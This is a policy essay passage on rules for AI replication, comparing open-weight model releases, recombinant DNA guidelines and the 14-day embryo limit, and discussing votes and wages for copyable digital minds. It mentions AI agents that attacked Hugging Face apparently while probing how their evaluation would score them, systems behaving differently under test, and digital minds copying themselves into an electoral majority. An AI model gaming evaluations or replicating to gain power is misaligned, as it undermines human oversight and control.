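Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from February. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from the previous November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later measurement of GLM-5.2's successor,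 GLM-5.3, and an earlier measurement of general ability.

| Measured by | Ability | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 for models from January to September 2025) |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open model when it came out.

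In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in hacking ability. Suppose a government had decided that month to ban the open release of any model as capable. If the ban had taken 250 days, as the EU's Digital Omnibus did, it would have started around December. By AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag for open models, comparable ones would have arrived between August and November, before the ban. If the lag were eight months or more, the ban might have been in time.

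So far the longer estimate looks better for this jump. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, and if Epoch counted its six to seven months from then, the model was at the level of January or February, before either closed model appeared. AISI had warned that its figure couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump. But a margin of a few weeks is too small to plan a law around. An agency would need the power to restrict a release before the dangerous model exists, and would have to use that power before the weights are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

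A late restriction would still keep later, stronger models from spreading if the countries with leading developers joined it. But some models already released are useful to criminals. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, on users who hadn't yet received the update. CrowdStrike, a security company, said the same month that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

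### The case for open copies

Defenders of open weights also worry about lock-in. If three or four companies hold all the strongest models, they decide what those models will discuss, refuse and recommend, and their customers can't change those decisions. People can retrain an open model to behave differently. DeepSeek's R1 avoided topics that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a retrained version that answered questions about them. DeepSeek couldn't prevent this, and its licence allowed it. But people can also retrain an open model to stop refusing to help with attacks, and nobody has found a way to allow only the good changes.

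One benefit of open release, according to AISI, is that providers can't alter or retire a model that somebody else is running. The libertarian Cato Institute argues in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that governments would also find it harder to interfere with access to information if people can run their own models.

Open weights also help outside researchers. AISI's transparency team needs weights for some of its work, and the Fudan experiments on self-replication used open models. New America's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) adds competition and public safety as benefits. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight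 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Open release spreads power less evenly than its defenders sometimes suggest. A model with two trillion parameters needs about two terabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter, so at first only companies, governments and well-equipped universities can run it. Individuals get similar capabilities later, through smaller models. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models from a year or less earlier.

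### Which choice is easier to undo

For a single model, keeping the weights private is easier to undo than releasing them, so waiting before a release has value in itself. NTIA's demand for evidence of marginal risk fits poorly with this, because the clearest evidence would be harm from a model whose weights are already public.

A general policy of keeping weights private is harder to judge. After ten years, a few companies might control the strongest models, employ most of the people who understand them, and have enough influence to keep the rule that protects them. The government could repeal the rule, but somebody would still have to build a competitive open model, and the only companies able to do so would have little reason to. This danger is more speculative than the loss of control over published weights, and competition among the closed companies might prevent it, but it is serious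 enough to count against a permanent ban.

The two dangers should be treated differently. Most new open models add little to what people can already download, so publishing them gives up little remaining control. Publishing a model with a new and dangerous ability gives up a great deal of control, and delaying it by some months harms its users comparatively little. Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3. Before publishing the weights, it reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. But Z.ai decided for itself when the model was safe enough to release, and if it was wrong, no regulator can reverse the decision.

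## Two rules from biology: recombinant DNA and the 14-day embryo limit

The oldest norm on AI replication dates from 2017 and most are much younger, so it is too early to know how they will change over time. Biologists have worked under comparable rules for about half a century. In 1976 the American government limited which genes scientists could copy inside bacteria, and in 1990 the British Parliament limited how long scientists could grow a human embryo in the laboratory. American officials relaxed their rule several times, and by 1982 it hardly restricted most experiments. The British limit is still 14 days, although Britain's regulator wants to double it.

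### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, such as a bacterium and a toad. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two researchers in California, showed that bacteria would take in such DNA and copy it each time they divided. They used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already shelved a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into the same species. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues had asked him what would happen if the bacteria infected somebody.

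In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. The moratorium was voluntary and would last only until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. There is no record of anyone breaking it.

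The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 140 people came, most of them molecular biologists. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, but they put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and the use of host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, worried that these provisional recommendations would harden into law.

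The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working practices, to P4, which had airlocks and was built for the most dangerous germs. They also set three levels, EK1 to EK3, for how weak the host bacterium had to be. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, K-12. At EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to pass on the new DNA outside the laboratory, and at EK3 tests in animals had to confirm this. A scientist copying a random sample of monkey genes needed P4 with an EK2 host or P3 with an EK3 host. NIH prohibited some experiments, including any deliberate release into the environment.

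### Six years of relaxation

The guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money, and many people thought this was too weak. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-containment experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, several of which would have bound private companies too. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none passed.

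NIH then loosened the guidelines in three main steps.

| In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Lower containment levels for many experiments; several classes exempt altogether; NIH's director may grant exceptions to the prohibitions |
| January 1980 | Most experiments with the K-12 strain need only P1 |
| April 1982 | No more outright prohibitions; the riskiest experiments need individual review instead |

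The experiment with monkey genes had gone from something close to a germ-warfare laboratory to an ordinary bench in under four years.

NIH could move this fast because the rules were conditions on its grants, and it could change those conditions without a vote in Congress. Its director had to publish a proposed change, allow time for comments and hear a committee's advice. If Congress had written the 1976 levels into a statute, each step in the table would have needed a bill. But Congress could also have passed a statute that didn't set the levels itself. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have left the details to a new national commission.

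The committee mattered as much as the legal form. NIH set up what became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, before the Asilomar meeting, and kept it going afterwards, so there was always a group whose job was to reconsider the rules. Its members were mostly scientists at first, but in 1978 the government enlarged it to 25 members and required about a third to come from fields such as law, ethics and public health.

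The containment levels let the committee make smaller decisions. It could move an experiment from P3 to P2 without declaring it safe, and could move it back if something went wrong. The levels also let scientists collect the evidence for changing them. Some of the best evidence came from Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH, who put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 bacteria and gave mice the live bacteria by feeding or injection. The mice didn't catch the virus. Many people in 1976 would have wanted to forbid this kind of experiment, but the guidelines allowed it at the highest level of containment. Under a flat ban, scientists could not have done the research that showed a ban was too strict.

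Other evidence supported the same conclusion. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease agreed that inserting foreign DNA wouldn't turn K-12 into a germ that causes epidemics. The strain had spent decades in laboratories and had lost much of what it needed to live in a human gut.

The historian Susan Wright disputes that the evidence drove the relaxation. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), she argues that scientists' wish to govern themselves and the race to build a biotechnology industry explain much of it. She points out that the agreement at Falmouth addressed epidemics but left open whether the bacteria could harm the people who handled them. The timing gives her argument some support. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, had bacteria making human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved the product in October 1982, six months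 after the last of the three revisions.

She may be right about the motives, but the scientists seem to have been right that the bacteria posed little risk, because nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA in the decades since. The committee also refused to go as far as making the guidelines entirely voluntary, which two of its members proposed in 1981. But the history can't show that the procedure would have caught a mistake. If K-12 had been dangerous in a way that the tests missed, the committee could have relaxed the rules just as smoothly until the first accident.

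### Why fourteen days

The first baby conceived outside the body, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. Fertility doctors could now create human embryos in a dish, and some were left over. In 1982 the British government asked a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to decide what the law should allow. Its 1984 report recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

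The biological reason was the primitive streak, a band of cells that appears at about day 15 and marks where the body's axis will be. Until about then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is arguably not yet a single individual. But the committee could have defended other dates. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested day 17, when the nervous system begins to form.

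Warnock also gave a practical reason for the limit. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". She denied that the committee had picked the number at random, but she accepted that it was arbitrary in the sense that a nearby number might have done as well. A rule based only on the primitive streak would have had scientists and inspectors arguing over what they saw under a microscope, whereas an inspector can check a limit in days just by reading the log.

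Parliament used both tests in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. According to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that the Act created, nobody may keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first. The 14-day limit therefore sets a countable deadline even if the streak, the event that is supposed to matter morally, has not yet appeared.

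The limit was also a political bargain. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. Five years later, the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research under a strict limit. Scientists accepted a ban on work they couldn't yet do in exchange for legal protection for the work they were already doing.

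### When the limit began to cost something

For its first 26 years the rule prevented almost nothing, because embryos in the laboratory rarely survived much beyond a week. *Human embryo research*, an article by the London law firm Bristows, says that the people who drafted the Act considered growing an embryo for longer than 14 days "a purely imaginary notion". Scientists can easily respect a limit they have no way of reaching, so their compliance in those years is little evidence of whether it was in the right place. People often cite that long compliance, and the limit's adoption by at least a dozen countries, when they praise it as a model of good regulation.

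In May 2016 two teams, one in Cambridge and one in New York, reported that they had grown human embryos for 12 to 13 days. They stopped because of the 14-day limit. That week the philosopher John Harris proposed extending the limit to 21 days, according to BioEdge. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, held a workshop that year and later published the participants' views, as the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* describes.

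The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional society whose guidelines many universities, funders and journals follow, was the first to change its rule. On 26 May 2021 it relaxed its 14-day limit without setting a new one, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021). It asked each country to discuss the matter publicly, and allowed longer experiments to go to special review where there was broad public support and the law permitted them. British law did not permit them, so nothing changed in Britain.

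The HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days in late 2024. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that its chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced this at a conference of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity for people affected by infertility and genetic conditions. Scientists hope that studying embryos in their third and fourth weeks would help explain miscarriages and some birth defects. This period is hard to study otherwise, because a woman may not yet know that she is pregnant, and tissue donated after abortions is available only from later stages. The Trust adds that the limit deters research even on days 12 and 13, since projects that come close to it have trouble getting permission and money. The Trust, which campaigns for a change to the limit, also cites two surveys and a public dialogue as evidence that the British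 public is open to a change.

In late 2026 the limit was still 14 days. Hansard (2026), the official record, shows that when the House of Lords debated fertility law on 4 June, the minister, Baroness Blake, didn't defend the number. She said the government couldn't reform the Act in that session because the legislative programme was full. A rule can therefore survive without the government defending it. Parliament has substantially amended the Act only once, in 2008.

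Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA who opened the debate, wanted ministers to have the power to extend the limit by statutory instrument, which is secondary legislation and needs much less parliamentary time. She also mentioned the risk that legislators would "pile in with restrictions" once the Act was open to amendment. Even people who want a 28-day limit therefore have reason to leave the law alone if they think a new vote might bring back the majority of 1985. In its own briefing for the debate, *House of Lords debate* (2026), the HFEA asks for reform in three areas, including the power to fine clinics, but doesn't mention the 14-day limit.

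The Nuffield Council has been consulting the public ahead of a decision on the 14-day rule. Its *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describes an 18-month project with about 200 people in community conversations and about 100 more at a citizens' summit. The participants do not vote on the outcome. The council expected to publish its findings in the summer of 2026. In December, the web page for its *Public dialogue* still included the question of whether it was time to revisit the rule.

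The Dutch Parliament did find time to revise its embryo law, so a busy timetable doesn't explain why the 14-day limit survived there. On 10 November 2026 the Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Scientists could previously use only embryos left over from fertility treatment, which are already too old to show the first hours after fertilisation. Creating embryos for research was arguably a harder moral question than extending the limit, since Warnock's committee had supported it by only nine votes to seven. Yet the new law keeps the limit at 14 days, although the Health Council of the Netherlands had recommended 28 in 2023. The law passed by only three votes, so losing a few supporters over a second controversy could have defeated it.

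A serious argument for keeping the 14-day limit is that if scientists ask to move a limit as soon as they can reach it, and legislators agree, then it never limited anything, and nobody has reason to trust the next one. People who voted for research in 1990 because of the limit could fairly feel cheated. But most of them knew they were voting on a compromise between irreconcilable views, and a compromise can be renegotiated when the facts that shaped it have changed. Still, it seems that anyone who wants 28 days should be able to explain why they won't later ask for 42.

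### Cloning and the definition of an embryo

The 1990 Act, which Parliament thought had banned cloning, prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. People then imagined that human cloning would be done that way. In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep by a different method, cell nuclear replacement. They removed the nucleus from an unfertilised egg and put in material from an adult sheep's cell. The ban didn't cover this method because an unfertilised egg isn't an embryo.

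The result might not have been an embryo in law either. The Act defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete", and Dolly was created without fertilisation. Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the ProLife Alliance, a party that opposed abortion and embryo research, asked the High Court to rule that the Act didn't cover cloned embryos. He wanted to show that the government had no legal basis for licensing cloning research, so that Parliament would have to reconsider the issue. The court agreed on 15 November 2001.

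This meant that nobody in Britain needed a licence to create a cloned human embryo or put one in a woman's womb, and an Italian fertility doctor was already telling journalists that he might come. The government rushed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act through Parliament, and it became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. Its main provision made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Cloning embryos for research stayed unregulated until the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court in January 2002.

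The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed in March 2003 that the 1990 Act covered cloned embryos. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had meant to protect live human embryos outside the body. In his view, the Act mentioned fertilisation because Parliament knew of no other way to make an embryo, and the wording set when protection began. Parliament had never heard of the cloning technique, so it couldn't have intended to exclude cloned embryos. By comparison, he said, a court could apply an old statute about dogs to an animal that people hadn't considered a dog when the statute was passed, but couldn't apply it to cats. In 2008 Parliament dropped the reference to completed fertilisation and replaced the emergency Act with a general rule about which embryos doctors may implant.

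The courts therefore repaired the definition without Parliament's help, but this took 16 months from the first judgment to the last, and for two of those months Britain had no rule on cloning research. A court could similarly read the Beijing red line on AI according to its purpose, and might decide that the rule does not cover an agent starting a helper on its operator's servers. But a judge can do this only where the purpose is clear, and the signatories' purpose is less clear than Parliament's was. There may also be no court to interpret an international agreement.

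Parliament could act within three weeks because almost nobody wanted cloned babies. Internationally, the same consensus did not produce a UN treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed one against cloning babies, but the United States, Costa Rica and others would accept only a treaty that also banned cloning embryos for research, which Britain and others refused. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. A Council of Europe protocol does bind the states that have ratified it, but Britain has not, and the United States still has no federal law against cloning a baby.

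Human cloning is thus a mixed precedent for an international red line, although *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) cites it as a precedent. No birth of a cloned human has been confirmed. National laws and stigma probably helped prevent one, but so did the difficulty and danger of the procedure and the fact that hardly anyone has a use for it.

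The definition has again become hard to apply, because scientists can now make structures that resemble early embryos from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. These embryo models are useful because researchers can make them in large numbers and, so far, without the legal limits on embryos. A limit in days doesn't suit them, because a model may start at about day 5 of normal development and skip later stages, so its age in the dish doesn't show how far it has developed.

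In Australia, an old legal definition unexpectedly covered something new. The regulator decided that one type of embryo model met the definition of an embryo, and research on such models effectively stopped there, according to a PoliticsHome article calling for new British legislation. The article warns that a British minister or court could do the same in reaction to an alarming advance. Britain has only a voluntary code of practice, drawn up in Cambridge. Progress Educational Trust's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* explains that the Nuffield Council wants Parliament to separate models from embryos in law and to forbid anyone from implanting a model in a woman or an animal. The Council would also forbid models capable of feeling pain or awareness, if those ever become possible. Because that last rule would depend on what a model can feel rather than how it was made, it might last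 longer than a rule about fertilisation or days, but an inspector would find it much harder to check.

### Why one rule changed and the other did not

We can't tell from the two histories alone how much of the difference in outcome was due to legal form. NIH could rewrite its guidelines in a few months, while the British limit is in an Act of Parliament, but the rules differed in almost everything else too. Some smaller comparisons within each history are more helpful.

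Legal form clearly matters when the moral subject stays the same. The ISSCR and the British Parliament had the same 14-day limit, and by 2021 they knew the same science, but only the ISSCR changed the limit. Ministers can alter some parts of the 1990 Act by regulation. In January 2001 they used this power to extend embryo research, previously limited mainly to fertility and inherited disorders, to serious diseases. Although the subject was bitterly controversial, the change needed only one vote in each House. Ministers have also used regulations to change how long clinics may store embryos, as the HFEA notes, but they have no such power over the 14-day limit.

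Moral meaning can also keep a rule in place even when the rule is easy to change. When NIH began to review proposals for human gene therapy in 1985, it announced that it would not "at present" consider altering genes that patients pass on to their children. NIH could have deleted that sentence as easily as it lowered the containment levels, but the sentence stayed in its guidelines for more than thirty years. The Dutch vote fits this pattern, because legislators had a bill before them and still left the 14-day limit unchanged.

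The two rules also differed in how far evidence could settle the dispute. Researchers can test in mice whether K-12 carrying a virus's DNA causes illness, but no experiment can show that an embryo deserves protection on day 15 and didn't on day 13. Evidence does bear on some related questions, such as when an embryo could first feel anything, which is certainly later than day 28, and how useful the research would be. But the best evidence of its usefulness would come from the experiments the rule forbids. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics acknowledges in a briefing that relatively little is known about human development after day 14. Supporters of extending the limit call this ignorance the reason to extend it, and opponents can reply that the promised benefits are speculative.

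The two rules also differ in who gains from loosening them. Almost every molecular biologist gained from weaker containment rules for recombinant DNA, as did universities and the new companies. Laboratory workers and the general public would have borne the risk, but they had little organisation once the scare of 1976 and 1977 had passed. Far fewer researchers would grow embryos to day 28 if the 14-day limit were extended. The patients who might benefit don't know who they are, while the opponents are organised, often through churches. A government that extended the limit would therefore annoy many voters to please a few laboratories.

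In this respect, rules on AI replication look more like the recombinant DNA rules than the 14-day limit, because AI developers are rich and organised and gain from every relaxation. If the analogy holds, a technical limit on copying that a committee can revise is unlikely to stay too strict for long. The greater danger is that the committee will relax it too far. A prohibition could behave more like the 14-day limit if people come to see it as a moral boundary, or if it imposes no burden when legislators pass it and becomes burdensome only decades later.

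### Where the comparison breaks down

*E. coli* can double in number every twenty minutes, so fast copying isn't new. But bacteria stay in a flask unless somebody spills them, and the scientists of the 1970s could breed strains that died without chemicals found only in the laboratory. An AI system with access to computers can start another copy in seconds, and the copy is as capable as the original. Embryo research is slower than bacterial growth, and an inspector who visits twice a year can learn from a laboratory's log whether anyone kept an embryo for a fifteenth day. An operator of AI systems could start and stop thousands of copies before an inspector arrived, and the only log might be one that the systems could alter.

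Evidence about the E. coli strain K-12 accumulated because the strain stayed the same. A result from 1977 still held in 1982, so a committee could build one decision on another. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so a committee on AI replication might relax its rules based on tests of systems that nobody uses any more. It would have to ask for new tests with each model or leave wide safety margins.

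Bacteria also can't tell that they are in an experiment, so Rowe and Martin's mice would have stayed healthy whether or not anybody was watching. An AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how their evaluation would score them. A long record of good behaviour would reassure a committee less if the systems knew that good behaviour led to looser rules. Accumulated evidence did most to make it safe to revise the recombinant DNA rules, and this problem makes such evidence less reliable for AI. A flat prohibition isn't affected in the same way because it doesn't depend on passing tests, though someone still has to detect violations.

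The embryo case is closer to AI copying in one respect, because part of the dispute is about what the regulated thing is owed. The HFEA wants any reform to keep the embryo's special legal status, which rests on its potential to become a person. But an embryo can't object to a rule, influence how people interpret it, or ask for a different one. An AI system could do all three long before people agreed on whether it had moral status. A copying limit written purely for safety would then also limit how some possible persons may reproduce, and they might be among those asking to change it.

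## Reproduction rules for digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and might have moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. It could be an AI or an emulation, which is a working software model of a particular person's brain. If such minds exist, a rule about copying them also determines who comes into existence, and it could wrong the minds it governs.

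Nobody knows whether any current AI system has moral status. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But it also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within ten years.

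### Why human rules don't carry over

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, give the most detailed treatment of the problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely limit this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep or by issuing permits under a quota. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if we would accept such limits for humans with this ability, we can accept similar limits for digital minds that have it. The argument avoids prejudice against machines because the limits would apply to anyone, human or digital, who could reproduce that fast.

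Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give three reasons for regulating AI reproduction. First, if somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a country must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. Second, a universal safety net would soon require limits on reproduction. Third, companies and governments may lack the affection for the minds they create that usually protects children, so the law would have to prevent the creation of minds whose lives wouldn't be good enough.

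They place duties on both the original developer and whoever causes a particular copy to exist. If an office worker's agent started nine helpers, and the helpers had moral status, the worker might owe them something without knowing they existed. Creators should make minds that are likely to approve of having been created. Approval isn't enough, though, because a developer could design a mind that consents to misery. Even genuine consent can fail as a safeguard, because one unusually compliant digital worker could copy itself into an enormous underclass whose members all agree to their treatment.

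Bostrom and Shulman would adapt reproductive freedom to account for digital minds, much as campaign finance laws adapt free speech to account for billionaires. They also suggest that copies made through illegal mass replication might receive less political power than similar minds with a lawful origin, which would remove a motive for making them. This is in tension with a principle they take seriously, that beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status however they came to exist. They answer that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. But the copy would still be penalized for its maker's offence. American states once penalized children born outside marriage for their parents' conduct, and in 1972 the Supreme Court struck down one such law because the child had done nothing wrong.

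Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions tentatively, without fully endorsing them, and in 2023 they thought it was too early to call for government regulation.

### A thousand citizens and a billion votes

Suppose a country gives the vote to 1,000 digital minds and all their copies, and each mind copies itself once a month. Their number would double every month, reaching about a million after ten months and 1.05 billion after twenty, which is more than the electorate of India, the world's largest. A shortage of computers would slow this growth, but even if the number doubled only once a year, it would pass a billion in twenty years.

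A billion copies may not be a billion people. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If it is the same person, giving the billion copies a thousand votes might be fair at first, but copies that had lived apart for years would have a growing claim to separate votes.

| Rule | Digital votes after 20 months | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
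| No restriction | 1,048,576,000 | Human voters, who lose almost all influence |
| Copying limited to 1% growth a year | About 1,017 | Minds that want to copy themselves, and people who would have hired the copies |
| Votes shared among copies | 1,000 | Each copy, with about a millionth of a vote |
| Copies vote after 18 years | 1,000 | Copies while they wait, and everyone else when the wait ends |
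| No vote for digital minds | 0 | All digital minds, including the first thousand |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. In theory this is the neatest solution, because it removes only the political motive for copying. However, companies have no votes, so it is unclear what a copy made by a company would get. If the law instead divided the vote of the mind that was copied, an opponent could steal a digital citizen's file, run a million copies and reduce that citizen's vote to almost nothing. To prevent this, the law would have to count only copies that the original had agreed to.

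A waiting period only postpones the problem unless something also limits copying. In the example, about a billion new voters would arrive within twenty months of the first copies' eighteenth birthday. Legislators would also have to decide whether to measure the waiting period in calendar time or in the mind's own experience. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience 18,000 years in eighteen calendar years, and it could experience eighteen years in less than a week.

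Denying digital minds the vote is the most reliable way to protect human control, but it also leaves them dependent on human goodwill. People who couldn't vote have rarely fared well when they depended on others' goodwill.

Other rules that depend on the number of individuals have the same weakness. If a country spends $10 billion a month on a basic income for ten million people, each receives $1,000. Adding the billion digital citizens would cut this to about $9.45, which might still be enough to run a digital mind but not to feed a human. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) reproduces a similar argument about company law by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. If the law gave AI entities limited liability and required each to hold some capital, an owner could split one business among many entities with very little capital each, because creating an entity would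 cost almost nothing. The requirement would then have little effect.

### Falling wages and expensive humans

The economist Robin Hanson has studied what happens when employers can copy their workers, notably in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) and *The Age of Em* (2016). In his model, machines at first take over only some jobs and make human workers more productive, so their wages rise. Once machines can do most jobs, they mainly replace people, and wages can fall as fast as the price of computing.

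Suppose a digital accountant costs $2 an hour to run and the going wage is $40. Anyone who starts another copy gains $38 an hour, so people keep starting copies until the wage is close to $2, which is too little for a human accountant to live on. Digital accountants who refuse to work for so little don't stop wages from falling, because employers can make more copies of one who accepts. Over time, most of the workforce would be descended from minds willing to copy themselves and work for low pay, whether or not anyone wanted that. Humans who owned land, shares or computers could still become very rich.

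Digital minds might also displace humans without being hostile or having strange values. People who want a sincere companion, a digital child or an emulation of themselves could create minds that want to run their own lives. They might come to see these minds as persons and freely give them property and votes. The new digital majority would then have to decide how much to spend on biological humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so a human needs 120 times as much energy as a digital mind. Health services run by humans already refuse treatments that cost too much for each year of life they add. Digital voters with the same values could apply the same reasoning to humans.

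Each step in this argument is uncertain. People might refuse to give up power, and minds with human values would presumably also value gratitude, existing property rights and the survival of the species that made them. If digital minds were rich enough, supporting humanity would take a very small share of their wealth. Shulman and Bostrom point out that giving humans just 0.01% of resources could leave both sides better off than a fight over everything, because advanced technology would make the total so large. The bargain would be hard to keep once humans are a small minority. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it, and exact copying could help preserve those minds' values. But if developers design voters to support a settlement, the voters' agreement is poor evidence that the settlement is fair.

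A note on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, argues that the paper conflates two ways in which digital minds might outweigh humans. One mind might benefit far more from a resource than any human could, or ordinary minds might outnumber us. A limit on copying addresses only the second possibility.

### The case for letting digital minds reproduce

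Hanson expects most emulations to find life worth living even on near-subsistence wages, since they needn't suffer hunger or disease. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be much happier than humans while using fewer resources. On moral views that value creating good lives, a permanent limit on the number of digital minds would therefore prevent most of the good the future could contain.

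The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected this kind of reasoning with the slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On his view, a digital mind that nobody creates has lost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, a conclusion few people accept. Many people accept the weaker view that existing people deserve extra consideration, which would allow a limit on creating digital minds while humans work out how to live with them.

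The history of governments deciding who may have children is another reason for caution. In the twentieth century, more than half of American states passed laws that allowed officials to sterilise people they considered unfit. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed the sterilisation of repeat offenders and called procreation a basic civil right. China developed a large bureaucracy to enforce its one-child limit and kept the limit until 2015, more than twenty years after births had fallen below the level that keeps a population stable.

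Defenders of reproductive freedom can also argue that a cap is unnecessarily broad. Shared votes would protect elections, and a bond would protect the welfare budget, without stopping anyone who can support their copies from making them. The argument is strong for elections and budgets, although bonds would favour rich owners. It is weaker for wages, because copies compete with human workers however well their makers provide for them. A country that starts with a cap can also relax it later, whereas without one it may have millions of new citizens before it learns whether the bonds were large enough.

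### A right that creates its own defenders

Suppose the country in the voting example has 100 million human voters. After sixteen months it also has about 65.5 million digital voters, more than a third of the total and enough to block any change that needs a two-thirds majority. After seventeen months they are a majority. The EU took a little over eight months to pass its Digital Omnibus. A government working at that speed would have to propose repealing the right to copy by about the eighth month to finish in time. Digital voters would then number 256,000, about a quarter of one percent of the electorate, and it would be hard to convince people that this was an emergency.

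These voters might not all defend the right to copy. Every new copy pushes down the wages of those already working, so existing digital citizens could come to favour a limit on copying, as human workers have sometimes favoured limits on immigration. They would be much more likely to agree on defending their own votes.

Repeal would stop new copies but leave the old ones in place, as it would with open weights. The government might know where its digital citizens run and still have no right to delete them. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law would let the authorities suspend a dangerous AI system even if it were a legal person, provided they stored its weights and state and could restart it. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Their argument rests on protecting people from catastrophic harm, so it would hardly justify suspending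 a billion peaceful digital voters to win an election.

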